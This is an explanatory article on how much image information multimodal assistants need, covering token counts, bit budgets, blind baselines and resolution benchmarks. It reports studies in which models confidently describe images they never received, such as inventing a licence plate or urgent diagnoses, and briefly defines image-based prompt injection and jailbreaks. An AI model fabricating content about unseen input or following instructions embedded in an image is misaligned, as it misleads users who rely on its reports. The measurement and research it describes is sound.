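# How little input information multimodal assistants need to do their jobs

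## What an input budget limits

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. It is the core of multimodal assistants such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, which people use to ask about photographs, read invoices and charts, or operate a computer from screenshots. Between the camera and the answer, software shrinks, compresses and recodes the image, and any of these steps can discard information. An input budget is an upper limit on how much image data the model receives. Engineers can set it in pixels, bits, or visual tokens, the vectors that represent patches of the image and reach the language model alongside the text. The amount needed depends on the job, since naming the animal in a photo requires less input than reading the small print on an invoice. It also depends on the unit, so "90% less input" means little unless the unit is given.

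The usual reason for a budget is to limit computation and the money spent on it. Self-attention, the operation in which a language model compares every token with every other, requires computation that grows with the square of the sequence's length. *Less Is More — Until It Breaks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that visual tokens make up around 80% of the sequence in common multimodal reasoning tasks. Attention is only part of the computation, though. *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (Zhao, Dang and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic of reading a prompt as 2P(R + T₀), where P is the number of parameters in the language model, R the number of visual tokens and T₀ the number of text tokens. This grows linearly with R, but because T₀ is fixed, doubling R less than doubles the total. Across the paper's 650 measurements, computation rose roughly as R to the power 0.77, so doubling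 R multiplies it by about 1.7. Providers pass the cost on to customers. OpenAI's *Image cost calculator* shows 1,229 tokens and $0.004916 for an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels, or nearly $5,000 for a million such images.

An input budget also limits how much data has to be transmitted. A camera on a slow link has to send the image before any model can process it, and *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) starts from this need to save bandwidth and storage. More speculatively, a budget might improve security, because an attack would have to fit within the same limit as the photograph, which could rule some attacks out.

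### From pixels to visual tokens

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored in 24 bits as three numbers from 0 to 255 for red, green and blue. A language model cannot process this grid directly because it works on a sequence of vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Software first resizes the image and cuts it into small square patches. A vision encoder, a neural network that has learned to describe images, then turns each patch into a list of numbers called features. The encoder's attention layers combine information across patches, so each patch's features also reflect what surrounds it. Finally, a small projection network maps the features to visual tokens, which are vectors of the same length as those the language model uses for words.

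LLaVA-1.5, an open research model from 2023 on which much of the work on token reduction still relies, is the simplest case. In *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) fixed its input at 336 by 336 pixels and used CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions. CLIP's patches here are 14 pixels wide, so 24 fit along each side, and *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026), a paper on discarding visual tokens, gives a 24 by 24 grid of 576 tokens. The count is the same for an icon and a 12-megapixel photo. The projection is a two-layer network, whereas in the original LLaVA it was a single matrix, which gave the visual tokens the same dimensionality as word embeddings (*Visual Instruction Tuning*, 2023). The model then places the visual tokens before the user's text, an arrangement that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes in its overview of the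 field.

Alibaba's Qwen-VL models instead use more tokens for larger images. In *Qwen2-VL*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) replaced the encoder's fixed table of positions with a two-dimensional position code that works for any grid, and merged each 2 by 2 block of neighbouring patches into one token. With 14-pixel patches, an image of 224 by 224 pixels gives 16 by 16 patches, which merge into 64 tokens. Markers for the start and end of the image bring the total to 66. Qwen2.5-VL kept this scheme. It resizes both sides of the image to multiples of 28 pixels, and each token covers a 28 by 28 pixel square (Qwen Team, *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, 2025). Qwen3-VL uses 16-pixel patches, so each token covers a 32 by 32 pixel square.

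Other designs fall between these two. The InternVL models choose a grid of at most twelve tiles, mainly by the shape of the image, resize the image to fill that grid and use 256 tokens for each tile. Google's open Gemma 4 models cap the number of tokens per image, and Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists caps of 70, 140, 280, 560 and 1,120. *A Table Is Worth 64 Tokens* (2026), which tests such models on documents, reports 64, 121, 256, 529 and 1,089 tokens for the same family. The two lists agree because the second gives the sizes of the largest square grids that fit under the caps in the first. One Gemma 4 model, with 12 billion parameters, has no vision encoder and instead maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight to vectors with a single matrix multiplication.

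*VTCBench* (2025), a benchmark of long text rendered as pictures, calculates how many tokens several models use for one 896 by 896 pixel image. The table adds counts for LLaVA-1.5, Claude and GPT-6.1 Sol, calculated by applying their token-counting rules to the same image.

| Model | How the count arises | Visual tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 896 × 896 input, then 4 × 4 blocks of patches averaged | 256 |
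| LLaVA-1.5 | shrunk to 336 × 336, 14-pixel patches | 576 |
| Qwen3-VL | one token per 32 × 32 pixels | 784 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32-pixel patches, 1.2 tokens each | 941 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | one token per 28 × 28 pixels | 1,024 |
| Claude | one token per 28 × 28 pixels | 1,024 |
| InternVL3.5 | four tiles and a thumbnail, 256 tokens each | 1,280 |

The gap widens on larger images because the services apply different limits. *Know When to Zoom* (Vohra and Xu, 2026) compares how four vendors handle a 4000 by 3000 pixel photo. Newer Claude models shrink it to 2212 by 1659, which makes 4,740 tokens. Gemini's default setting uses 1,064 tokens. GPT-6.1 Sol keeps the full size by default and uses about 14,100 tokens, while the open model Qwen3.8-27B, which also keeps the full size, uses 11,750. Developers who have never thought about an input budget are therefore already working under one, and its size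 varies by a factor of thirteen between vendors.

### Three budgets that do not convert into one another

A resolution budget caps the number of pixels. Meeting it requires downsampling the image, or shrinking it to fewer pixels, before it reaches the model. A bit-rate budget caps the size of the compressed file, usually in bits per pixel (bpp), which is the file size in bits divided by the number of pixels in the image. A token budget caps the number of visual tokens.

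A model can meet a token budget by fixed reduction or by content-based selection. Gemma 3's averaging is a fixed reduction, applied the same way whatever the image shows. Token pruning is a content-based selection that discards the visual tokens a scoring rule ranks as least important, so which tokens remain depends on the image or the question. The method in *Don't Ask the LLM*, for instance, keeps 192, 128 or 64 of LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens.

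File size, pixel count and token count do not always shrink together. Compressing a photo makes the file smaller, but software has to decode the file before the model can use it. Decoding restores the image to its original width and height, though it may look blurred or blocky. The token count depends only on those dimensions, which are the only inputs to the function Anthropic publishes for computing it for Claude. A heavily compressed file therefore yields as many tokens as the original, so compression saves bandwidth but does not reduce the cost of inference. OpenAI accordingly sets separate limits of 30,000 patches per image and 512 megabytes per request.

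Downsampling an image saves tokens only in models whose token count depends on the image's resolution. For these models, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Using the Right Benchmark*, give the conversion as 1/D² = 1 − C, where D is the factor by which each side shrinks and C is the share of tokens saved. Halving both sides saves 75% of the tokens, and shrinking them tenfold saves 99%. They point out that downsampling saves nothing in a model with a fixed input size, because the model's own software stretches the small image back to the standard size. LLaVA-1.5, for example, uses 576 tokens even for a thumbnail. InternVL behaves similarly, but for a different reason. When Zhao and colleagues raised the image size from 224 to 2048 pixels, its number of tiles stayed the same for 70.2% of the questions, while the token counts of the Qwen-VL models grew between 34 and 88 times.

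Token pruning leaves the image file and its pixels unchanged. The encoder still processes the full image, and because patches exchange information inside it, a remaining token can contain information from patches whose own tokens were removed. Some methods prune later, after the first layers of the language model, when the text tokens have already received information from all the visual tokens. Keeping a tenth of the tokens therefore restricts the input less than deleting nine tenths of the image.

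The same number of tokens can carry different amounts of detail. At a given setting, Gemini uses as many tokens for a small image as for a huge one of the same shape. Vohra and Xu printed short codes on plain backgrounds of different sizes and measured the smallest letters that Gemini 3.8 Flash could read half the time. The letters had to be 0.15 of a token tall on a background 1024 pixels wide, but only 0.06 on one 8000 pixels wide. Each token carried finer detail on the larger image, so a budget of 1,120 tokens fixes the price of a Gemini call but not how much detail the model receives.

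A budget in bits per pixel (bpp) allows more information for larger images. A rate of 0.1 bpp allows 1.2 million bits for a 12-megapixel photo and about 410 bits for a 64-by-64-pixel image. To cap the information that enters regardless of image size, a budget has to be in bits per image.

### One photograph in bits

A raw photograph of 1000 by 1000 pixels takes up 1,000,000 × 24 bits, or 24 megabits (Mbit). Compressed to 0.1 bpp, it takes up 100,000 bits, or 12.5 kilobytes. That rate is a reasonable example because the nine models in the compression benchmark by Zhang and colleagues struggled to keep track of what an image showed below it. A raw thumbnail of 64 by 64 pixels takes up 64 × 64 × 24 = 98,304 bits, almost the same as the compressed photograph.

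The size of the tokens in bits is the number of tokens times the length of each vector times the precision of each number in it. Qwen2.5-VL rounds the photo's dimensions to 1008 by 1008 pixels, which gives 36 by 36 squares and 1,296 tokens. In the 7-billion-parameter version, each vector has 3,584 numbers. At 16 bits per number, a common precision, the total is 1,296 × 3,584 × 16, or about 74 Mbit.

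| Form of the photograph | Size | Visual tokens in Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels, 1000 × 1000 | 24 Mbit | 1,296 |
| File at 0.1 bpp, decoded at full size | 100 kbit | 1,296 |
| Raw thumbnail, 64 × 64 | 98 kbit | 4 |
| The 1,296 tokens themselves (7B version) | 74 Mbit | |

The compressed file and the thumbnail differ by less than 2% in bits but by a factor of 324 in tokens. They also keep different details, so assistants given the same number of bits can fail on different questions. The thumbnail uses 24 bits for every cell, and each cell covers a square of the original nearly 16 pixels wide, so a letter 12 pixels tall is lost. A codec, the program that compresses and decodes the file, can use more bits where the picture varies and fewer on blank sky.

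The tokens in the last row are three times the size of the photograph they came from because each one takes up 57,344 bits but covers 28 by 28 pixels, which hold only 18,816 bits. The 57,344 bits are a nominal size, the capacity of the format, which depends on the language model and not on what the image shows. According to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report*, the vectors have 2,048 numbers in the smallest version of the model and 8,192 in the largest. The same photograph therefore occupies 42 Mbit in the smallest version and 170 Mbit in the largest, but this doesn't mean that the largest has received four times as much information about the scene. A nominal size based on vector length can also be too low. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes how that model takes further features from three levels of the encoder and adds them inside the first three layers of the language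 model, which raises the nominal number of bits per token without changing the token count.

What the vectors contain about this particular image cannot exceed what the pixels contained. The encoder is a fixed function, so the same pixels always give the same vectors, and there can be no more distinct outputs than there are distinct inputs. A file of exactly 100,000 bits can take 2^100,000 different values. At most 2^100,000 different sequences of tokens can follow from it, however many the 74 Mbit would have room for. Information theory states this as the data-processing inequality. If S is the scene, X the pixels that arrive and V the vectors computed from them, then

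I(S; V) ≤ I(S; X),

where I(S; X) is the mutual information, the number of bits that X reveals about S on average. The encoder does bring in something new, namely what it learned in training about images in general. That knowledge is the same for every photo, though, and can at best help the model to guess what a blurred patch probably showed. The extra room in the vectors serves convenience: it spreads features out in a form that the next layers can use with simple operations.

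The stage that passes the fewest bits limits how much information about the scene reaches the model, and no later stage can add more. Enlarging the 64 by 64 thumbnail back to 1000 by 1000 pixels produces 24 Mbit of pixels and 1,296 tokens, but these still carry at most 98,304 bits about the scene. Conversely, cutting the number of tokens may restrict the input very little, because each token can hold many bits. Two visual tokens of Qwen2.5-VL-7B have a nominal size of 115 kbit, more than the whole compressed file, and a budget of 64 tokens allows 3.7 Mbit. It is hard to measure how much of that capacity the vectors use, so a token budget alone gives only a very loose guarantee in bits.

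### Benchmarks and attacks

Most of the evidence on tight budgets comes from a handful of public question sets.

- POPE consists of yes-or-no questions about whether a photo contains a certain object, and serves to catch models that report things which are not there.
- GQA has short-answer questions about the objects in everyday photos, their attributes and their positions.
- MMBench covers a wide range of perception and reasoning with multiple-choice questions, and repeats them with the options reshuffled so that lucky guesses count for less.
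- MMStar is a multiple-choice set whose makers picked questions that need the image, a precaution against the many that a model can answer blind.
- SEED-Bench tests nine kinds of image understanding, also by multiple choice.
- OCRBench measures the reading of text in 1,000 images; some papers give the score out of 1,000 and others as a percentage.
- ChartQA has questions about the values and trends in charts.

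Liao and colleagues class OCRBench and ChartQA as sensitive to resolution, and GQA, MMBench, POPE and MMStar as general.

An adversarial image is one that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model give the output the attacker wants. A jailbreak is a text or image input that makes a model produce content it was trained to refuse. In image-based prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in an image, such as a line of small print in a screenshot, and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user.

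## Measure what the assistant can answer with no image

An assistant can answer many questions about a picture without seeing it. If a user asks what colour the bananas in a photo are, "yellow" will usually be right even if the assistant never received the photo. Most of a model's 60% score on images shrunk to thumbnails may therefore come from the wording of the questions, general knowledge and luck. Running the same test with no images gives the model's accuracy from these sources alone, called the blind baseline. The evidence for a small input budget is how far the model scores above that baseline.

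*Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), which introduces a Polish benchmark, describes a test that removes the image but keeps the prompt and scoring rules the same. It adds the opposite control, which keeps the image and answer options but removes the question, because a model can sometimes pick the right option from the list alone.

Models score high on some widely used benchmarks without seeing the images. *MMGist* (2026) reports text-only accuracies of 66.7% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams, and 51.2% on MMMU, a set of college-level exam questions. It attributes these scores to questions whose wording leaves only one plausible answer and questions about facts the model has already learned. Careful question writing can avoid both problems. On the benchmark in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models answered only about 1% to 9% of the questions without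 the image.

### The Mirage study

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) measured blind baselines for four frontier models of the time: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro. It tested each model on six benchmarks, with and without the images. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic questions and video, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and general medicine. The prompt was identical both times, including instructions such as basing the answer on the visual evidence, and nothing in it indicated that the images were missing.

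The study divides accuracy without images by accuracy with them and calls the result the mirage score. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without images. Scores ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

These ratios include lucky guesses. The study's version of VQA-RAD has 430 yes-or-no questions, so a model that scores 75% with images would get a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random without them. The averages also hide a difference between models. Asadi and colleagues count the questions that three of the models answered blind on three of the benchmarks. By those counts, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 63% to 75% of their accuracy, but Gemini 3 Pro kept only 47% to 55%. That seems inconsistent with the paper's statement that blind accuracy exceeded what the images added for every pairing of model and benchmark.

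In a further experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B, a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a multiple-choice benchmark on chest X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat all the frontier multimodal models, and it beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. Alibaba had released the model about nine months before the benchmark came out, so its original training is unlikely to have included the test questions. It had learned patterns in how the questions and their wrong options are written. A model can therefore outscore the radiologists on ReXVQA without being able to read an X-ray, so keeping that score on a smaller image is no evidence that the smaller image is enough.

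### Answering as if the image were there

The blind baseline depends on whether the model is told that the image is missing. Asadi and colleagues ran GPT-5.1 again on MicroVQA, MedXpertQA-MM and MMMU-Pro, this time telling it that the image had been removed and asking for its best guess. Accuracy fell on all three. Of MMMU-Pro's 30 subjects, the model did better without the notice in 23, worse in 5 and equally well in 2. They suggest that the notice makes the model cautious, so that it reasons from the information given explicitly in the question, and that without the notice it describes an imaginary picture and in doing so draws on patterns in the benchmark that it otherwise wouldn't use. They present this explanation as an inference and have not traced it inside the model.

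Silent removal is the better control for testing a budget, because a shrunken or compressed image also reaches the model without any warning that detail is missing. A baseline from the "best guess" prompt could be too low, which would make the budget look better than it is.

The baseline also has to come from the vision-language model itself, not the language model inside it, because the two can differ a good deal. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) found that LLaVA scored 39.8% on text-only exam questions, while Vicuna, the language model it builds on, scored 53.9%. LLaVA was also far more overconfident.

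### Removing the questions that need no image

Asadi and colleagues propose B-Clean, a method for cleaning existing benchmarks. Every model being compared first answers the questions without images. The evaluator then deletes each question that at least one model got right and tests all the models on the remaining questions with images. This removed about three quarters of the questions from each of three benchmarks.

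| Benchmark | Model | No image | With images | With images, cleaned set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 41.1% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 39.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
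| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 22.1% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 23.2% |

The MicroVQA scores on the cleaned set are about what random choice among five options would give, but the models may still have got something from the microscope images. The filter keeps only the questions that every model got wrong without the image, and wording that misleads a model without the image may well mislead it with the image too. The filter also deletes questions that need the image but that some model guessed by luck. If three models chose at random among five options, it would delete 1 − (4/5)³, or about 49%, of all questions. Asadi and colleagues advise using the cleaned scores only to compare the models that took part in the cleaning.

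### The image adds far more in some domains than in others

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, applied the same deletion rule to 4,751 questions from ten domains, using five models that included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At least one of the five answered 2,190 of the questions, or 46%, without the image. The rule flagged 61% of the multiple-choice questions and 86% of the yes-or-no questions, but they calculated that random guessing would have flagged even more, 70% and 97%. The 17.5% flagged among open-ended questions is more informative, because a model can hardly get those right by chance.

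Averages over the five models are more useful than the count of flagged questions. The average gain from the image, before rounding, ranges from 0.012 on MedXpertQA-MM to 0.773 on DocVQA.

| Domain | Material | No image | With image | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocVQA | scanned documents | 12% | 89% | 77 points |
| TextVQA | text in photos | 9% | 84% | 75 |
| InfoVQA | infographics | 34% | 88% | 54 |
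| VQA-RAD | radiology images | 31% | 67% | 36 |
| PathVQA | pathology images | 28% | 46% | 18 |
| ReXVQA | chest X-rays | 61% | 74% | 13 |
| Video-MMMU | lecture videos | 39% | 49% | 11 |
| MMMU-Pro | academic exams | 6% | 10% | 4 |
| MicroVQA | microscopy | 57% | 60% | 3 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | medical exams | 41% | 43% | 1 |

The small gains at the bottom are somewhat suspect, because most of the models could write only 128 tokens per answer, which leaves little room for reasoning. The 10% score on MMMU-Pro with images is also far below the 68% to 81% in the Mirage study, where images added between 17 and 40 points on MedXpertQA-MM. The large gains at the top are easier to trust, because the answer to a question about a document is usually printed on it. A budget that doesn't lower scores on medical exam questions may therefore be useless for invoices, though language models can also guess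 some of the words in a text.

### Corrected retention

Papers on reducing the input usually report retention, which is accuracy with the reduced input as a share of accuracy with the full input. *E2S-Pruner* (2026), a paper on discarding visual tokens, is typical. It divides the reduced score by the full score on each of six benchmarks and averages the results, without subtracting what the model would score with no image. On one of the benchmarks, POPE, the full score is 85.9. Random guessing would score about 50 on its yes-or-no questions, so a model that ignored the image could still have about 58% retention.

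Corrected retention subtracts the blind baseline from both scores. If A(budget), A(full) and A(blind) are the accuracies with the reduced image, the full image and no image, then

corrected retention = (A(budget) − A(blind)) / (A(full) − A(blind)).

Suppose a model scores 70% with full images, 60% with reduced images and 50% with no images. Its raw retention is 60/70, or 86%. Full images add 20 points to the no-image score and reduced images add 10, so its corrected retention is 10/20, or 50%.

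A simple model of the test shows why subtracting blind accuracy makes sense. Suppose the image determines the answer to a share v of the questions, and the assistant answers the rest with accuracy g, as it would with no image. Total accuracy is then A = v + (1 − v)g, so A − g = v(1 − g). Dividing the budget's value by the full image's value cancels 1 − g and leaves v(budget)/v(full). In the example, v falls from 0.4 to 0.2, so the reduced image determines the answers to half as many questions as the full one. The subtraction also removes lucky guesses, since the blind run contains as many of them on average.

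### What the correction misses

Corrected retention is sensitive to errors in the baseline. The model in the example would keep 60% of the image's contribution if its blind accuracy were 45% instead of 50%, and only 33% if it were 55%. On a test of 500 questions, sampling error alone is about four points either way. Where the full image adds very little, as in Ahmed and colleagues' run on MedXpertQA-MM, the formula divides one small, noisy difference by another, so the result is meaningless and the benchmark can't be used to test a budget.

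A model that declines to answer without an image causes a different error. In the same study, GPT-5.5 returned an empty response to 79% of the image-free questions. If declining lowered the measured baseline in the example to 20%, corrected retention would rise to 80%, even though the model might guess as freely as before when given a blurred picture. It is safer to run the blind test twice, once without comment and once with a request to guess, and to subtract the higher result, or the chance level of the question format if that is higher still.

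A blind run only partly detects leaked benchmark questions. If a model memorised questions with their answers, it can recall them without the image, which correctly raises the baseline. Asadi and colleagues saw signs of this familiarity when naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy. But a model might recall other answers only when a thumbnail lets it recognise a memorised picture. The correction would then overstate how much detail the thumbnail contains. Only private or newly written questions protect against this.

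Average accuracy can also hide changes in individual answers. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating VLM Token Pruning Right?*, compared answers question by question before and after discarding visual tokens. On Qwen3-VL-8B, keeping a fifth of the visual tokens produced new wrong answers that lowered accuracy by 8.85 points and new right answers that raised it by 7.76, for a net drop of about one point. Many of the new right answers had little to do with the image. On LLaVA-1.5, they looked at questions the model got wrong with all its visual tokens but right with fewer, whichever tokens were kept. The model also answered about 45% of these questions correctly from text alone when 196 tokens were kept, and 76% when 16 were kept.

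Li and colleagues propose taking only the questions that the model answers correctly with the full input and reporting how many it still gets right when the input is reduced. This removes the accidental gains but still credits the model for questions it could answer without the image. An evaluator can exclude those questions too, though this makes the test smaller.

### Confident answers about missing images

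None of these scores separates wrong answers from admissions that the image is unreadable. This matters to users because an invented invoice total looks like a real one. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images that they never supplied. On average, the models they tested described the missing images with no sign of doubt more than 60% of the time, and most did so 90–100% of the time when the prompt included a common instruction to rely on visual evidence. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate from a missing image. When repeatedly asked to diagnose missing medical images, it often reported melanoma or a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

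Newer models are not reliably better at declining to answer when the image is missing. OpenAI tests this by removing the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the earlier model o3 gave confident answers 86.7% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A few months later, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported 34.3% for GPT-5.1 and 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on prompts with strict output rules. With lenient rules, the figures were 34.1% and 54%. OpenAI attributes part of the increase to prompts such as "Only output an integer", where GPT-5.2 prioritized the required format over declining to answer. Software that reads invoices or forms often requires this kind of format.

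Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to training. They prove that the best possible model that ignores the image has a training loss only slightly above that of the best model overall. The gap is exactly

I(answer; image | question),

the information that the image adds about the answer once the question is known. If the questions give most answers away, training barely penalises a model for ignoring the picture. Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so a model never learns what to do with one.

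Their remedy is to train on those cases. They fine-tuned ten open models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image, and trained them to decline the last three. The rate of unsupported answers to such inputs fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. The blank and wrong images were needed for this improvement. When the researchers trained one of the models without them, its rate rose from 45% to 77% with generic refusals as examples, and to 96% with valid images alone.

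The training also makes models decline questions they could answer. Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined 2.6% of questions with a valid image before training and between 3.5% and 25% afterward, depending on the random seed. In one trained version, the share of questions declined rose from 29% to 63% as the researchers blurred valid images. An assistant with little input should decline more often as the image gets worse, but accuracy counts each refusal as an error, so a model that guesses and is sometimes right will score higher. A budget test should record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

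## Lowering the image resolution

Downsampling replaces each block of neighbouring pixels with a single pixel of roughly their average colour, so the differences within the block disappear. If each side of a photo shrinks tenfold, each block is 10 by 10 pixels. A red bus that fills half the photo is still recognisable, but a phone number on the side of the bus, in digits 10 pixels tall, becomes a row of pinkish dots.

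The sampling theorem sets an exact limit for regular patterns. A grid of pixels can represent alternating dark and light stripes only if each stripe is more than one pixel wide. Shrinking each side of an image by a factor D turns a stripe of w pixels into one of w/D pixels, so the smaller image can show the stripes only if w is larger than D. If the software averages pixels, finer stripes blend into an even grey. If it skips pixels instead, they can reappear as broad stripes that were never in the scene. This effect is called aliasing, and attackers can exploit it. Similar reasoning gives a rough minimum for letters, which are less regular. A capital E has three bars and two gaps, so a clean copy needs about five rows of pixels.

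The reading tests by Vohra and Xu gave results close to this figure. On their smallest background, 1024 pixels wide, all seven models read half of the printed codes at a letter height of 6 pixels or less. Larger images needed taller letters because the services shrink those images first. Claude models provide a direct check of this effect because their current limit keeps 1.74 times as many pixels per side of a large image as the older one. On images 8000 pixels wide, switching to the older limit raised the smallest readable letter height by a factor of 1.73 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. On images 4096 pixels wide, the factor was only about 1.55, so shrinking explains most, but not all, of the effect.

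### A plateau, then a steep fall

In *VisualDeltas*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on HiTab, a set of 1,584 questions about tables with nested headings. They rendered the tables as images and shrank them in steps to measure how performance changed with resolution.

| Width and height kept | Pixels kept | 7B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 67.1% | 59.0% |
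| 80% | 64% | 68.0% | 60.7% |
| 60% | 36% | 68.0% | 59.7% |
| 40% | 16% | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| 20% | 4% | 56.5% | 44.1% |
| 10% | 1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |

The 7B model was as accurate with a sixth of the pixels as with all of them, but it lost half its accuracy over the next two reductions in resolution. Huang and colleagues describe the 3B model's curve as similar. The curves do have similar shapes, but the 3B model had already lost three points at 40% resolution, and at 20% it kept 75% of its full accuracy, compared with 84% for the 7B model. A resolution that works for a large model may therefore be too low for a small one.

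The image size at which scores start to fall should depend on the size of the letters. Letters 25 pixels tall at full size would be 10 pixels tall at 40%, 5 at 20% and 2.5 at 10%, which would put the fall about where Huang and colleagues found it. In a table with letters twice as tall, the fall would come at half those percentages. Scores fell after less shrinking in *MM-OptBench* (2026), which tests whether models can set up optimisation problems from text and images. Three models averaged 16.1% at full size, 15.6% when each side was reduced to 60% of its length, 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%.

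Huang and colleagues call the 33.4% at the lowest setting close to chance. That seems wrong, because the model has to write out each answer, and a random guess would rarely match. Some tables probably had letters large enough to survive, and the wording of the question gives some answers away. A run without images would have separated the two. The same gap affects their comparison of five benchmarks, all with the 7B model:

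| Benchmark | Images | Full size | 10% of each side | Raw retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiTab | nested tables | 67.9% | 33.5% | 49% |
| WikiTableQuestions | Wikipedia tables | 66.4% | 40.0% | 60% |
| VQA v2 | photos | 60.0% | 50.6% | 84% |
| GQA | photos | 40.0% | 33.4% | 84% |
| MathVision | maths problems | 24.9% | 24.0% | 96% |

They explain the last row by the simplicity of the images in MathVision, which are mostly clean diagrams and expressions, so the difficulty is in the reasoning. The model may also have got little from these images even at full size. Its accuracy was 25%, and a model that ignored the diagrams would also produce a flat curve.

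Shrinking an image can also make the model's answer longer. On HiTab, the 7B model wrote longer answers about the shrunken tables, especially for questions that it got right only at full size. The extra text tokens offset some of the money saved on visual tokens.

### Curves in pixels

Results given as percentages of the original size are hard to apply to other images. In *Res-Bench*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used absolute sizes instead. They collected 1,200 questions about images over 1344 pixels on both sides, after removing questions that two strong models could both answer from the text alone. They then shrank every image to twelve sizes, with the long side ranging from 112 to 1344 pixels, and tested eight models.

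| Model | 112 px | 224 px | 448 px | 896 px | 1344 px |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 42.0% | 48.2% | 57.1% | 59.6% | 59.5% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 47.4% | 51.0% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 36.2% | 44.5% | 53.2% | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| InternVL-2.5 | 40.3% | 46.0% | 53.3% | 55.7% | 55.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-2.6 | 36.3% | 43.6% | 50.3% | 55.1% | 58.5% |

These models are now old, but their results follow the same pattern as those on HiTab. Most gain little above 900 pixels and lose more with each halving below that. The average also combines very different tasks. According to Li and colleagues' linear fits, going from 112 to 1344 pixels adds about 2 points on questions about the overall scene and about 46 on reading text.

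To measure stability, Res-Bench adds three numbers to the average accuracy. Spearman's correlation coefficient is 1 if accuracy rises with every increase in size. The absolute continuous error (ACE) adds up the changes in accuracy between neighbouring sizes, ignoring their sign:

ACE = |A₂ − A₁| + |A₃ − A₂| + … + |A₁₂ − A₁₁|,

where A₁ is the accuracy at the smallest size and A₁₂ at the largest. The relative continuous error (RCE) divides ACE by average accuracy, so that weak models do not look stable merely because they have little to lose.

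ACE counts a steady rise as well as ups and downs, so it is easy to misread. MiniCPM-o-2.6 never did worse on a larger image, so its ACE of 22.2 points is just the difference between its first and last scores. GPT-4o has a lower ACE, 15.7, even though its score does dip. Subtracting the overall rise from ACE leaves only the ups and downs, which come to 0 for MiniCPM-o-2.6, about 1 point for GPT-4o and about 6 for Qwen2.5-VL. With 1,200 questions, even 6 points spread over eleven steps may be largely noise.

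### One thumbnail, two very different results

Shrinking images hurts some models much more than others. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) introduce ContraSense, a benchmark of generated images that defy common sense, such as a black banana or a boat in a bathroom. Each image is 1024 by 1024 pixels and comes with six multiple-choice questions. When they shrank the images to 64 by 64 pixels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 54.02% to 8.68%. GPT-4.1, which scored 60.03% at full size, barely changed, and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision declined gently.

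The scoring rule makes the fall look steeper than it is. Each image gets the score of the weakest of its six answers, so one mistake fails the whole image. If all six questions were equally hard and the errors independent, a score of 54% would mean 90% accuracy on single questions, and a score of 8.68% would mean 67%. These conversions are rough because the real questions differ in difficulty, but a drop from 90% to 67% is probably closer to what a user would notice.

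Lin and colleagues attribute the collapse to Qwen's variable number of visual tokens. Under Qwen2.5-VL's rules, a full image gives about 1,370 tokens and the thumbnail gives 4. Llama first rescales every image to a fixed size, which they think keeps its input similar to its training images. They suggest that GPT-4.1's result comes from training on images of many sizes, but nobody outside OpenAI can check this.

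Preprocessing could explain much of the contrast. If OpenAI's service enlarged small images before encoding them, GPT-4.1 would have received the thumbnail spread over many patches, as Llama did. But enlarging adds no information, so if GPT-4.1 answered from the thumbnails, they must have contained nearly everything it had used in the full images. That is plausible, because ContraSense excludes images in which the relevant object is small. If so, Qwen failed on thumbnails that still showed most of what it needed, and its 8.68% is weak evidence of how many pixels the job requires.

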